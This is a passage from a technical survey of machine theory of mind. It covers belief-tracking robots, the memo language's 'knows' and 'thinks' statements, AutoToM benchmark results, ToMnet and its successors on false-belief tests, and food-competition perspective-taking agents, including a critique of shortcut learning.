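Angelopoulos and colleagues worked through two cases in which the person sends the robot for the ball and the robot reports that it has found the teddy bear. If the person asks it to try the other side, the model infers that the person now knows about the swap and still wants the ball first. If the person tells it to pick up the toy in front of it anyway, the model infers that the person still thinks this toy is the ball, and it keeps that estimate until the person can see the robot carrying the bear.

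The second conclusion is uncertain, because someone who says "pick it up anyway" may not believe the robot, or may believe it and not mind which toy goes first. Here again, two pairs of belief and desire lead to the same action. The model favours the first pair because it assumes the person cares about the order of the toys. A robot could ask the person which explanation is right.

In an online experiment, 110 people each used one of four versions of the robot.

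| Version | Starts on the side the person chose | What it says at the first toy |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires | yes | the toys have moved; asks whether to take this one or go to the other |
| Beliefs only | not by design | the toys have moved |
| Desires only | yes | it is picking up the object the person suggested |
| Neither | no | it is picking up the object |

Afterwards the participants rated how well the robot had understood them and kept them informed, and the experimenters combined these ratings into a score for perceived theory of mind. The version that used both beliefs and desires scored higher than the one that used only desires (p = 0.045) and the one that used neither (p < 0.001), but not significantly higher than the one that used only beliefs. Ratings of how clear and predictable the robot was showed the same pattern. Trust differed significantly only between the version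 that used only beliefs and the one that used neither, although Angelopoulos and colleagues had expected the clearest robot to be the most trusted.

Only the two versions that told people about the swap scored well, so participants may simply have liked being told. A robot with no model of anyone's mind could produce the same sentence by announcing every change it found, but the experiment didn't include such a robot for comparison. The explanations were scripted, and the experiment collected ratings without testing whether people ended up with correct beliefs about the toys. Devin's comparison with a robot that announced everything was a better test of what belief tracking adds.

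### "Knows" is not enough

A Bayesian model can attribute a false belief to an agent only if its hypotheses include false beliefs. TrueBelief failed in the food-truck experiment because its hypotheses included none. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) trace this difference to a single statement in memo, a programming language for writing Bayesian models of agents who reason about each other. The language's statements include "chooses", "wants", "knows" and "thinks".

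The difference between the last two is easiest to see in a classic test with a candy box. A child looks inside and finds a pencil. A friend outside the room has not looked, and the child has to say what the friend will expect to find. In memo, the programmer can write the friend's belief like this, in simplified form:

```
box: contents = pencil
friend: thinks[ box: contents' = candy ]
friend: chooses a guess to match contents'
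```

"Thinks" opens a second model inside the first, with its own variable, contents′, which can have a different value from the original. The friend guesses candy. "Knows" creates no second variable. It gives the friend access to the one that already exists:

```
box: contents = pencil
friend: knows(box.contents)
friend: chooses a guess to match contents
```

Now the friend guesses a pencil, which is also what three-year-olds typically predict. Chandra and colleagues consider a reduced language, memo-junior, that has "knows" but neither "thinks" nor "observes", the statement that updates a belief in the light of evidence. A programmer can state that the friend knows what is in the box, or leave that statement out. The programmer cannot write that the friend is wrong about the contents, because the program has only one variable for them and it already holds the truth. More data or better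 probability estimates would not remove this limit on what the language can express.

The same gap separated Leonardo's second belief store from a single store with tags. A designer might not notice the gap, because "knows" is the natural choice until someone is wrong. "Knows" runs faster and uses less memory than "thinks" because it only points to existing information. Among 24 published memo models, "knows" appears 87 times and "thinks" 43 times.

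The full language guards against a related error, in which the observer's own knowledge is mistakenly included in its model of the target. Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali but doesn't know which bar he has chosen. A programmer might carelessly write that she goes to the bar where he is. An ordinary probabilistic language runs this program and predicts that they will almost certainly meet. Memo rejects it because Zoe doesn't know where Ali is, so her choice has to be based on what she expects him to do.

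Chandra and colleagues assume only for the sake of argument that young children fail because they can't represent false beliefs. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the infants who fetched the toy for the mistaken searcher, unless they used some simpler rule. The point about the language holds even if memo-junior doesn't describe real three-year-olds.

### The price of a plan for every hypothesis

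Adding false beliefs makes the calculation much larger. The cookie table had four rows, and the chance of each reach was given. In a realistic task, the observer has to compute that chance for each row by working out what someone with that belief and desire would do. The second food-truck experiment had 24 possible worlds, and the model prepared a plan for every combination of world and initial belief the student might have.

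The number of possible worlds grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects that could each be in any of five places allow 5¹⁰ worlds, nearly ten million, and a belief assigns a probability to each. Finding the best plan under partial observability is intractable in general, even for one agent with one belief. Baker and colleagues used approximate planners, which they note can handle problems with millions of states, but inverse planning has to run the planner again for every hypothesis. Splitting the task into parts, as the tidying robot does, reduces the computation for each plan but not the number of hypotheses.

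Inverse planning also requires people to write down the possible hypotheses. According to *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), its strength is that beliefs and desires are explicit variables, so a researcher can change one and see the effect. Its weakness is that people must specify by hand how the world works, what the target agent values and how it chooses, and the results can suffer when real behaviour doesn't fit those assumptions. The designers of the food-truck model could list every arrangement of trucks in advance, but nobody can list everything a person in a kitchen might want or believe.

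### Letting a language model propose the hypotheses

Language models are trained on enough text about kitchens and food trucks to suggest what a person there might be thinking. Several recent systems use a language model to generate these suggestions and still use Bayes' rule to weigh them.

In a small demonstration, Chandra and colleagues gave the language model DeepSeek v4 the manual for memo and a question about a traveler's beliefs. Travis, who lives in San Diego, wants to visit Rachel, who studies somewhere in the University of California system. He looks up which campus she attends and buys a plane ticket. The question is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. The model wrote a memo program that listed nine campuses and scored how attractive it would be to reach each one by car, train or plane. For Irvine it scored the car at 4, the train at 2 and the plane at −2. For Berkeley the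 scores were 1, 0 and 5. With β set to 1, someone going to Irvine would fly about 0.2% of the time and someone going to Berkeley about 98% of the time, so the ticket is strong evidence against Irvine. The language model supplied the geography, and the memo program did the inference. Chandra and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, not a benchmark result.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated more of the process in *AutoToM*. Given a story and a question, their system proceeds roughly as follows:

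1. A language model extracts what an observer could see or hear, such as states, actions and remarks, and puts it in order of time.
2. It proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question, for example an observation and a belief.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable and drops the implausible ones.
4. It estimates each factor in the Bayesian formula, such as how likely the action would be given a certain belief and goal. Ordinary arithmetic then combines the estimates.
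5. If the answer is still too uncertain, the system adds another variable or an earlier moment of the story and calculates again.

The last step uses a score, U = −H − α|M|. H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one option is certain and about 0.693 when two are equally likely. |M| is the number of mental variables, and α is the penalty for each one. In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The question is whether she thinks they are fresh. With only her observation and belief in the model, the system gave each answer a probability of 0.5, because those two variables didn't establish whether she had noticed the damage. The score was −0.733, below the threshold of −0.693, so the system added her goal and her action. A florist who wants a beautiful bouquet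 would not use roses that she knew were ruined, so her action is evidence that she thinks they are fresh.

This is the case in the cookie example where the goal is known, which is why the action was informative. The threshold is also rather lenient, since with two possible answers and the same small cost, the system would stop once one answer reached a probability of about 64%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of questions, using GPT-4o as the language model, and compared it with GPT-4o answering directly.

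| Question set | What it contains | GPT-4o alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi | short stories about moved objects | 77.0% | 88.3% |
| BigToM | everyday stories such as Kavya's | 82.4% | 86.9% |
| MMToM-QA | long records of a person's actions, in video and text | 44.0% | 75.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | several people interacting, in video and text | 63.6% | 81.4% |
| Hi-ToM | beliefs about beliefs | 50.0% | 72.5% |
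| Average | | 63.4% | 80.9% |

The gain is largest where the system has to explain a long series of actions, the task inverse planning was made for, and smallest on the everyday stories. Forward inference with a good belief store still beats general Bayesian reasoning on stories where the answer depends on who saw what. On ToMi, which uses such stories, the specialised program SymbolicToM scored 98.6% by keeping explicit records of each character's beliefs.

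AutoToM was almost as accurate when it chose its own variables as when Zhang and colleagues specified the right ones by hand, which raised the average only to 82.7%. Choosing the right moments mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when the system considered only the last moment of a story, and also fell when it considered every moment, apparently because irrelevant events interfered with its inferences. Dropping implausible hypotheses early had little effect on accuracy, but without that step the system used 53% more text.

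Zhang and colleagues later reported that a revised version of *AutoToM* also beat large reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. According to a summary of that version, it averaged 82.4%, against 73.9% for the reasoning model o3-mini. Both o3-mini and GPT-4o are now several generations old, so the size of the advantage over current models is unknown. It may well have shrunk, since it depends on how many mistakes the language model makes on its own.

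The system's language model sometimes proposes hypotheses unrelated to the question or misjudges how likely an action is when several hypotheses are similar. Bayes' rule cannot correct either error. In the cookie example, an observer who thought that people reach for the box they believe contains what they want only 70% of the time would put the probability of "wants cookies" at 0.66 instead of 0.86, even though the calculation would still be correct. The food-truck model gets these probabilities from a planner that anyone can inspect, while this system relies on a language model's estimates of what people do.

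Researchers have since applied the approach to robots that work with people. The system in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) helps a person build a structure that the two see from different sides, without being told what the person's side should look like. For each candidate design, a language model predicts what the person would do next, given how the structure looks from their side. The system then compares these predictions with what the person has done and updates the probability of each design. The language model replaces the planner, and the system infers the person's goal rather than a mistaken belief.

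Every such system has to query a language model many times for each inference, which is slow for a robot that must respond while someone is still reaching. *MindZero* (2026) skips the explicit calculation by training a model that handles both images and text to list the person's likely beliefs and goals, with a probability for each, in one go. This output has the same form as a Bayesian observer's, but the model doesn't compute the probabilities from a stated account of how the person acts, so an engineer who doubts one of them has no factors to check.

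## ToMnet: a neural network that learns to predict other agents

Designers of hand-built robots and Bayesian models have to write down how a target turns what it sees into beliefs, and beliefs into actions. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to do without that description. Their neural network, ToMnet, learns to predict what other programs will do by observing them move around small mazes. It has no planner, visual filter or list of possible beliefs. Many later networks build on it or use it as a baseline.

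### Three networks and one question

Each maze is a grid of 11 by 11 squares with walls and coloured objects. For each step of an episode, ToMnet receives the agent's move and a stack of 11 by 11 grids, with one for the walls, one for each object and one for the agent. The input does not include what the agent wants, how far it can see or how its program works.

ToMnet consists of three smaller networks. The character net reads several past episodes of one agent and condenses them into a short list of numbers, e_char. These should capture what is stable about the agent, such as which object it prefers. The mental net reads what the agent has done so far in the current episode and produces a second summary, e_mental, which should capture what is temporary, such as what the agent has already come across. The prediction net combines both summaries with the present state of the maze:

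e_char = f(past episode 1) + f(past episode 2) + …

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

prediction = h(present state, e_char, e_mental)

Training adjusts f, g and h together. The names describe what the designers intended, and nothing forces e_mental to contain anything like a belief.

ToMnet predicts three things: the agent's next move, which objects the agent will have consumed by the end of the episode, and how much time it will spend on each square from now on. The third prediction, called the successor representation, gives less weight to later steps. ToMnet computes it for three horizons, from the next few moves to nearly the whole episode. The agent's later behavior provides the only training signal. Each prediction has a penalty, or loss, that is larger when the network gave the actual outcome a lower probability.

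Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because the network is trained to learn about new agents. In each training round, it receives a few past episodes of an unlabelled agent and predicts that agent's behaviour in a new maze. The network's weights capture what all the agents have in common and work like a Bayesian prior. The two summaries capture how each agent differs, and the network computes them afresh for each agent without further training, which is much faster than inverse planning.

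In a first experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five possible moves. ToMnet's predictions closely matched those of an ideal Bayesian observer that knew how the probabilities were distributed across agents. In a second experiment, each agent had a favourite object to pursue, but a fifth of the agents were penalised so heavily for each step that they usually took the nearest object. If ToMnet saw an agent make a long detour to an object, it predicted that the agent would seek the same object in the next maze. It had learned to use the effort of walking as evidence of preference, which Baker and colleagues had to build into their food-truck model.

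The third population consisted of neural networks that had learned to act by trial and error. Some were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both. The table shows how much each part of ToMnet contributed to its predictions about agents that were not in its training data. Lower losses mean better predictions.

| Parts in use | Next move | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
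| Prediction net only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

A loss of 1.12 on the next move means the network typically gave the actual move a probability of about 0.33, and a loss of 0.73 means about 0.48. Guessing evenly among five moves would give a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 1.61. When the experimenters fed the full network the character summary of a different agent, its loss rose to 1.69, worse than guessing. The network's predictions therefore depended heavily on having the right agent's summary.

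ToMnet's summaries also split the agents with sight but no memory into two groups its designers had missed, those that followed walls clockwise and those that followed them anticlockwise. Someone building a planner that assumes rational behaviour would have no reason to include either habit.

### Swaps in and out of sight

To test how ToMnet handles false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents with sight and memory. Each agent earned one reward for reaching a marked square, the subgoal, and another for then consuming its preferred object out of four. It saw only a 5×5 window centred on itself. When it stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly trading places.

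If the swap happened outside the agent's field of view, its input stayed the same, so its next move couldn't change, and it would head for a place where its object no longer was. The agent is in Sally's position in the Sally-Anne test, with the swap replacing Anne's action. ToMnet was trained on 40 such agents and then tested on 40 others.

In the version closest to the Sally-Anne story, the agent saw its favourite blue object and then had to walk away from it along a corridor to the subgoal. The experimenters forced it along this path and varied its length, so that a swap happened either within view or beyond it. Without a swap, the best next move was to turn back to the left. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability of that move:

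Δπ = 100% × (π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)) / π(left | no swap)

Δπ would be 75% if a swap lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, and 0 if the swap made no difference. For the real agents, the probability dropped sharply when the swap was at most two squares away and stayed the same when it was farther away. ToMnet predicted this pattern even though it saw every swap.

A hand-made corridor might happen to suit the network, so the experimenters also sampled ordinary mazes. They let each agent walk to the subgoal, kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object on the way, and compared what happened next with and without a swap. Here they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

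D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the probabilities of the agent's moves in the two cases, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. D is 0 when the swap changes nothing and is largest when P and Q have no move in common. The experimenters calculated D once from the agents' real probabilities and once from ToMnet's predictions. The two results again matched in their general pattern, although the paper gives no single score for how closely.

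An agent that goes to its object's old location eventually sees that the object has gone and changes course. ToMnet also predicted this correction over longer horizons, even when the agent had not seen the swap. Pepper's logic cannot represent such a correction.

### A soft limit of visibility

The agents could see no further than two squares, so a swap three squares away could not change their next move. ToMnet learned a gradual limit instead of this sharp one. It predicted less of a reaction the further away a swap was, but it still predicted some reaction to swaps the agent could not have seen.

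Leonardo's filter, by contrast, is all or nothing. ToMnet's soft limit was an error in this test because every agent had the same 5×5 window, though it would be reasonable for an observer that was unsure how far a target could see. An observer that relied on ToMnet would sometimes expect a person to know about something that had happened out of their sight.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained the network on a mixed population of agents, whose windows ranged up to 9×9. ToMnet now had to infer how far each agent could see from that agent's past episodes. It predicted that distant swaps would affect agents with large windows more. This is level 1 perspective-taking based on behavior, without any geometry. The network's summaries clearly separated blind agents and those with 3×3 windows from the rest, but hardly distinguished 7×7 from 9×9. Agents with those two window sizes behave much alike,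 so an observer has little evidence for telling them apart and little to gain from doing so.

Most surprisingly, a network trained only on episodes without swaps showed the same pattern of predictions on the test with swaps. The agents in its training episodes were the same as before, but the objects in their mazes never moved, so each object was always still where the agent had last seen it. The network therefore could not have memorised how agents behave after an unseen swap. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that an observer can learn that agents act on their own picture of the world just by watching competent agents with limited sight. They do not attribute this to anything special in the network's design.

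### Asking for the beliefs themselves

So far, ToMnet could only predict behaviour. To get it to state beliefs, the experimenters first trained the agents to report where they thought each object was. For each of the five objects (the subgoal included), an agent spread its probability over 122 options, one for each square and one for "not in the maze". ToMnet received a matching output and learned to reproduce these reports from the agent's visible behaviour, with the loss

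L = −Σₖ Σₛ bₖ(s) log b̂ₖ(s)

where bₖ(s) is the probability the agent gives to object k being at place s, and b̂ₖ(s) is ToMnet's estimate of it. The correct answer in this training is the agent's belief, whether or not it is true. The network therefore loses points if it puts an object where it really is when the agent thinks it is elsewhere.

As expected, ToMnet predicted that an agent's beliefs would change when a swap happened in its view and stay the same when the swap was out of view. It also predicted that agents with 9×9 windows would notice swaps from farther away. Here too, the limit of visibility was gradual rather than sharp.

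An agent's report and its next move both come from the same internal memory, but the report doesn't affect the move. ToMnet therefore learned to predict what an agent would report if asked. In a Bayesian model, by contrast, changing the belief changes the predicted action.

Rabinowitz and colleagues do not expect this method to scale in its present form, because it rests on two assumptions that fail in the real world. The first is that the observer can train on other agents' actual beliefs. A programmer can read these out of an artificial agent, but people reveal their beliefs only partially and occasionally. They suggest that an observer might learn from its own beliefs instead, though these could be a biased and noisy guide to anyone else's. The second assumption is that the observer can predict a target's beliefs about everything. Five objects in a small maze already require 610 probabilities.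 People instead work out what someone believes about a particular thing only when they need to know it. To do the same, a network would need some compact summary of a target's beliefs that it could query as needed.

### Does it model false beliefs?

The swap test is better designed than a single Sally-Anne story. The network had to give different answers depending on whether the agent could see the swap, so it couldn't pass by always naming the original place. But it could pass every version using only the rule that agents go where they last saw an object, which was also enough for Leonardo.

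An even cruder rule, that distant squares rarely affect an agent's next move, might explain part of the result. A network that had learned only this rule would also predict no reaction to a distant swap, without predicting that the agent would return to the old place. Both measures record only how much a swap changes a prediction, not what the prediction was. The belief reports are stronger evidence because they require the network to output where the agent thinks the object is.

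Nikita Krasnytskyi and Fabio Cuzzolin make a broader criticism in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). They built an open-source variant, ToMnet-N, and tested it on false beliefs. It predicted the agents' paths accurately, but they attribute this mainly to pattern recognition, helped by training data that included about a tenth false-belief scenarios. The original network's training without swaps answers the objection about training data. Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin also left out the mental net, the part that reads the current episode, so their results are weaker evidence about the full design. The general worry about shortcuts is still sound, and it extends to language models. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* reports that accidental cues can yield up to 99% accuracy on some theory-of-mind tasks,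 and *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) finds that training on false-belief questions does not carry over to variations.

The test conditions limit the claim more than any of this. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) points out that ToMnet could see the entire environment and did not have to act in it. An observer that sees everything knows about every swap, so it only has to work out what the target missed. It never has to allow for things that the target knows and it does not. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) makes a related criticism of the false-belief test in general, that it casts the child as an uninvolved onlooker.

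The 40 agents in the final test were also closely related to the 40 in training. Each set came from only ten trained networks. The experimenters turned each network into four agents by relabelling the objects in its input, so that an agent that liked blue became one that liked pink. The ten networks in the test had learned the same task by the same method as those in training, and differed mainly in their random starting points. Predicting them is an achievement, but it is little evidence that ToMnet can predict agents of a new kind. In the experiment with random movers, ToMnet did worse on types of agent it had not trained on. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) adds that ToMnet had only modelled artificial agents.

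Training took two million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million in all. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports a calculation by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger, a co-author of the food-truck study, that a baby who learned to infer goals this way by the age of six months would need about 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Such a network therefore could not be trained on people in the same way, although the comparison is a little unfair, since a baby has much innate equipment for the task and ToMnet started from nothing.

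Nguyen and Gonzalez introduced an early alternative, CogToM, in 2020. It compares new situations with stored examples instead of training a large network, and according to Mao and colleagues, it predicted agents in similar mazes accurately after fewer observations. However, it requires data on the rewards that the agent received.

### An observer that misses things too

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network*, took away the complete view. Their network, ToMMY, follows an actor through three rooms and sees only the room the actor is in, because the light goes off in the others. The test runs as follows:

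1. The actor starts in a room with several keys, and both it and the observer see where they are.
2. It crosses a room with coloured balls, which are there only to distract.
3. In the last room it finds a box, whose colour determines which key it needs.
4. While it is on its way back, the keys may trade places in the dark.
5. It enters the first room again. The observer sees where the keys are now, and has to predict where the actor will go.

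To answer, the observer must remember both the original places of the keys and the colour of the box. ToMnet compresses an agent's past into a single summary, which easily loses such details. ToMMY keeps a separate record of each past moment. It picks the ten moments of the current episode that are most relevant to the present one and uses them to search its records of earlier episodes. It predicted the actor's future positions more accurately than ToMnet did. The weight it gave to each moment peaked at the visits to the key room and the box room, where the necessary information was.

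The gain is mainly in memory. The observer missed the swap but saw the keys before and after, so it had information about their new positions by the time it had to answer. The actors were hand-written programs that kept believing an object was where they had last seen it until they detected that it was gone. A network that learned this rule would need nothing more to model their beliefs.

In 2021, Boyuan Chen and colleagues built an observer that worked from images of a robot searching for food among obstacles. In its false-belief test, the observer and the robot had different views of the scene. According to *ToP-ToM* (2023), the observer did better in these scenes than in scenes where it shared the robot's view. If false beliefs were the main difficulty, the observer would be expected to do worse, so the two sets of scenes may have differed in other ways.

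### Learning from one's own beliefs

In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) took up the suggestion that an observer could train on its own beliefs. Their program first acts in a maze, where it sees its goal only within a 5×5 window and keeps an explicit probability for each place the goal might be. A network learns to predict these beliefs, the goal and the next move from the program's behaviour. The program then applies this network to other agents, on the assumption that they work in a similar way. Leonardo's designers made the same assumption, but Leonardo reruns its own belief code for each person, while this network learns a link between behaviour and belief once and then uses it directly.

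The experiment compared this network with one that had no belief output. Both had to pick the actor's goal from four identical-looking objects, so chance was 25%. Each maze supplied 30 training episodes. The table shows the largest gap in each condition.

| Condition | Training mazes | With beliefs | Without beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test episodes | 25 | 69.45% | 67.57% |
| Actor can't yet see its goal | 15 | 58.17% | 51.11% |
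| Other objects in line with the goal, goal in view | 120 | 56.67% | 43.83% |
| Other objects in line with the goal, goal out of view | 120 | 46.28% | 35.06% |

Learning to predict beliefs helped the network predict goals, especially in confusing situations. In ordinary situations, the benefit was under two percentage points. Bianco and colleagues also tested the network on actors that planned less thoroughly, or moved faster or slower, than those in training. Accuracy fell for the poorest planners and for slower actors, but stayed about the same for faster ones.

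The study shows that an observer doesn't need labels for other agents' beliefs, at least when those agents resemble it. It doesn't test false beliefs, because the objects in the mazes never moved. An actor that hasn't yet found its goal simply doesn't know where the goal is. The accuracy figures measure predictions of goals, so they don't show how often the predicted beliefs were right.

*BOSS* (2022) supplies the missing labels directly. It is a collection of videos of people communicating through gaze, gesture and posture, labeled with what they believe about the objects around them. This makes it possible to train on people instead of programs, but someone has to collect such labels for each new kind of situation.

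### Beliefs about beliefs

ToMnet's belief output covers only first-order beliefs. Wang and Wang (2025), in *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, tested whether a network trained only on first-order beliefs could handle higher-order ones without further training. They trained a small language model from scratch on only written Sally-Anne scenes with first-order questions, so it had no general knowledge. It learned to answer these questions almost perfectly. They then gave it second-order questions, about what one character thinks another believes, and third-order questions.

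Guessing among the three containers would be right 33.3% of the time. Across six levels of complexity, the model answered between 56% and 79% of the second-order questions correctly, and between 46% and 69% of the third-order ones. Accuracy fell as the scenes included more characters and interactions. The largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, levelled off above 80% on both kinds of question.

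These scores show that some learning carried over, but comparing them with chance is a weak test of nested beliefs. If two characters have seen the same events, a model can ignore one of the names in the question and still answer correctly. Given a correct list of events, Pepper's logic loses no accuracy at higher orders of belief.

### Observers that act

Rabinowitz and colleagues named one further step, placing the network inside an agent that has to use its predictions. *ToMCAT* (2025) does this for teams. It keeps the character, mental and prediction nets, extends them to several teammates at once, and gives the predictions to agents that plan their own actions.

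In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), an agent uses a similar network to adjust to partners it has never met in a cooking game based on Overcooked. The network predicts which intention from a fixed list a partner has, such as fetching an onion. It does not predict beliefs, and during training the game supplies the correct intention.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) comes closer to the original problem. Its agent considers what others will conclude from its actions when choosing them, and in one version it predicts what another agent is observing instead of assuming that the other sees the same as it does. It uses the other's true observation only during training, as the correct answer for its prediction, which is possible in a simulator but not with a person.

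## Learning what an opponent can see: food competition and hide-and-seek

When two chimpanzees can both reach a piece of food, the dominant one almost always gets it. In 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues put a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee in facing cages with food between them, and varied what each animal could see. The subordinate got more food when the dominant couldn't see one of the pieces, so it seemed to take into account what the dominant could see.

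AI researchers have copied this experiment because it needs no language and comes with a natural reward. Unlike ToMnet, an agent that competes for food learns only from whether its own choice brought a reward, and nobody tells it what its rival can see.

### Food the rival cannot see

Aqeel Labash and colleagues built such an agent in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The subordinate is the observer and the dominant is the target. Each has a 180-degree field of view, and there are no obstacles. The subordinate starts at the left edge of a grid, facing right. The dominant and one piece of food appear at random within a 5-by-5-square area, and the dominant stays where it is.

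The subordinate gains 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see and loses 1,000 for eating food that it can. Each step costs 0.1 points, and an episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps. Staying away from the food therefore costs only 10 points. If p is the probability that the dominant can't see the food, going for it pays when

1000p − 1000(1 − p) > −10

which means p > 0.495, ignoring the cost of the few steps it takes to get there. The rewards give the agent almost no reason to be cautious.

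The network's input consists of grids of zeros and ones that mark the agents, the food and the squares the subordinate can currently see. Labash and colleagues compared two versions of this input. Self-centred (egocentric) input shows everything relative to the subordinate, so the scene turns when it turns. Map-like (allocentric) input shows the scene as a fixed overhead camera would, with a separate input for the direction the subordinate faces. This version gives the network no extra information, because squares outside the subordinate's view stay blank. The actions also come in two versions, one relative to the subordinate (forward, backward, left and right) and one fixed to the map (north, south, east and west). In both, the subordinate can also stay put, and it always turns to face the way it moves.

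One layer of the network picks out local patterns in the grids. Two ordinary layers and a short-term memory of 128 units follow. The agent needs the memory because it can lose sight of the dominant as it turns. For each action a in situation s, the network estimates the total reward to come:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − maxₐ′ A(s, a′)

V is the value of the situation and A is a rating of each action, so the best action has a Q equal to V and every other action has a lower Q. Training lasted 20 million steps. The agent acted at random at first, but only 10% of the time by 15 million steps.

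### Good at judging, worse at acting

Labash and colleagues first left out the movement and trained the network on labelled examples to predict whether the dominant could see the food at the start. With map-like input, the network was right more than 90% of the time after four passes through the training data and almost perfect after 20. With self-centred input, it reached only about 83% after 20 passes. The answer depends on how the dominant and the food are positioned relative to each other, which a map shows in the same way wherever the subordinate stands.

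In the full task, the order reversed. The agent with self-centred vision and self-centred actions took the food in 93.38% of the trials where it should have, and left it alone in 99.3% of the others. With map-like vision and actions, the figures were 78.49% and 95.89%, and map-like vision with self-centred actions gave similar results. The agent with self-centred vision and map-like actions took the food in only 32.59% of the trials where it should have. (The preprint of the study assigned this last figure to the agent with map-like vision and actions, and the journal version corrects it.)

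Self-centred vision and actions make the task easier because, once the agent has judged the dominant's view, it can follow a simple rule, such as moving forward when the food is straight ahead. An agent with map-like vision has to find both itself and the food on the map before it can choose a direction. The worst combination is self-centred vision with compass-direction actions, because the agent sees the food ahead but has to decide whether "ahead" is north or east without being given its own heading. Labash and colleagues caution that the food was always in the subordinate's view at the start. A map might help more when the goal is out of sight.

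An agent that stood still would score 100% on the avoidance trials, so those scores are less informative than they look. The weaker agents mostly failed by not reaching food that was safe to take. To test whether they had misjudged what the dominant could see, the researchers trained a simple decoder on each network's internal activity. For three of the four kinds of agent, the decoder could reliably identify whether the dominant saw the food. At least two of the three weaker kinds therefore had this information but did not act on it correctly.

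### Level 0 and the shortcut problem

Labash and colleagues describe their agents' perspective-taking as "level 0" rather than level 1. They coined the term for level 1 behaviour that appears only after extensive training. Their agents had gone through thousands of episodes of the same task, whereas children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training on them. The researchers also think the agents probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view. The only fact about that view that affected the reward was whether it included the food, and simpler cues were enough to establish that.

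Three of the same researchers later turned this into a general criticism. Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, warn that networks trained on such tasks may learn shortcuts, simple rules that score well without the ability the researchers had in mind. Their own food task is one of the examples. If the dominant is at position d, facing in direction u, and the food is at f, the dominant sees the food when

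(f − d) · u ≥ 0

Squares level with the dominant count as visible, so if the dominant faces right, it can see the food whenever the food is not in a column to its left. An agent can check this by comparing two column numbers, without representing what the dominant sees.

This grid world has no obstacles, so the comparison always gives the correct answer to the level 1 question. Scores therefore can't distinguish an agent that uses the comparison from one that takes the dominant's perspective. A barrier between the dominant and the food would distinguish them, and the chimpanzees did face barriers.

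Aru and colleagues find possible shortcuts in several other popular tasks. In repeated games where two players either cooperate or cheat, an agent can do well by copying the other player's last move, without predicting anything. Three agents that have to cover three landmarks may divide them up by starting position instead of inferring each other's intentions. The paper shows only that the tasks allow these rules, not that any agent used them.

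The problem is worse for agents that learn from reward, since they have no incentive to understand another agent if a simpler rule earns the same reward. The Sally-Anne test samples an ability that children acquired elsewhere, not by taking the test over and over. Aru and colleagues therefore recommend training agents in open-ended worlds with many different tasks, then looking for the parts of their networks that represent other agents and altering those parts to see what changes. They concede that complexity alone isn't enough, because even Hanabi, a card game that seems to require beliefs about beliefs, has statistical regularities that a network can exploit. A more modest check is to train a network on some kinds of situation and test it on others.

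### From unaware rivals to mistaken ones

*Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) presents a food competition designed for this purpose. Someone hides a large and a small treat in two of five boxes and may then move them. The player sees everything, but a wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent goes to the box where it believes the large treat is, or goes for the small treat if it has no belief about where the large one is. It stands closer to the boxes and wins if both choose the same one, so the player should pick the best treat that the opponent is not heading for. In the table, the large treat starts in box 1 and the small one in box 2.

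| What the opponent missed | What it believes | Where it goes | Best choice for the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | large in 1, small in 2 | 1 | small treat, in 2 |
| the large treat going into box 1 | small in 2 | 2 | large treat, in 1 |
| the large treat moving to box 3 | large in 1, small in 2 | 1, now empty | large treat, in 3 |
| the large treat going into box 1, and then the two treats trading places | small in 2 | 2, where the large treat now is | small treat, in 1 |

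The second opponent is ignorant of the large treat, and the third has a false belief about it. A player could handle both by taking the large treat whenever the opponent missed something, but this rule fails in the last row, where the opponent gets the large treat by accident.

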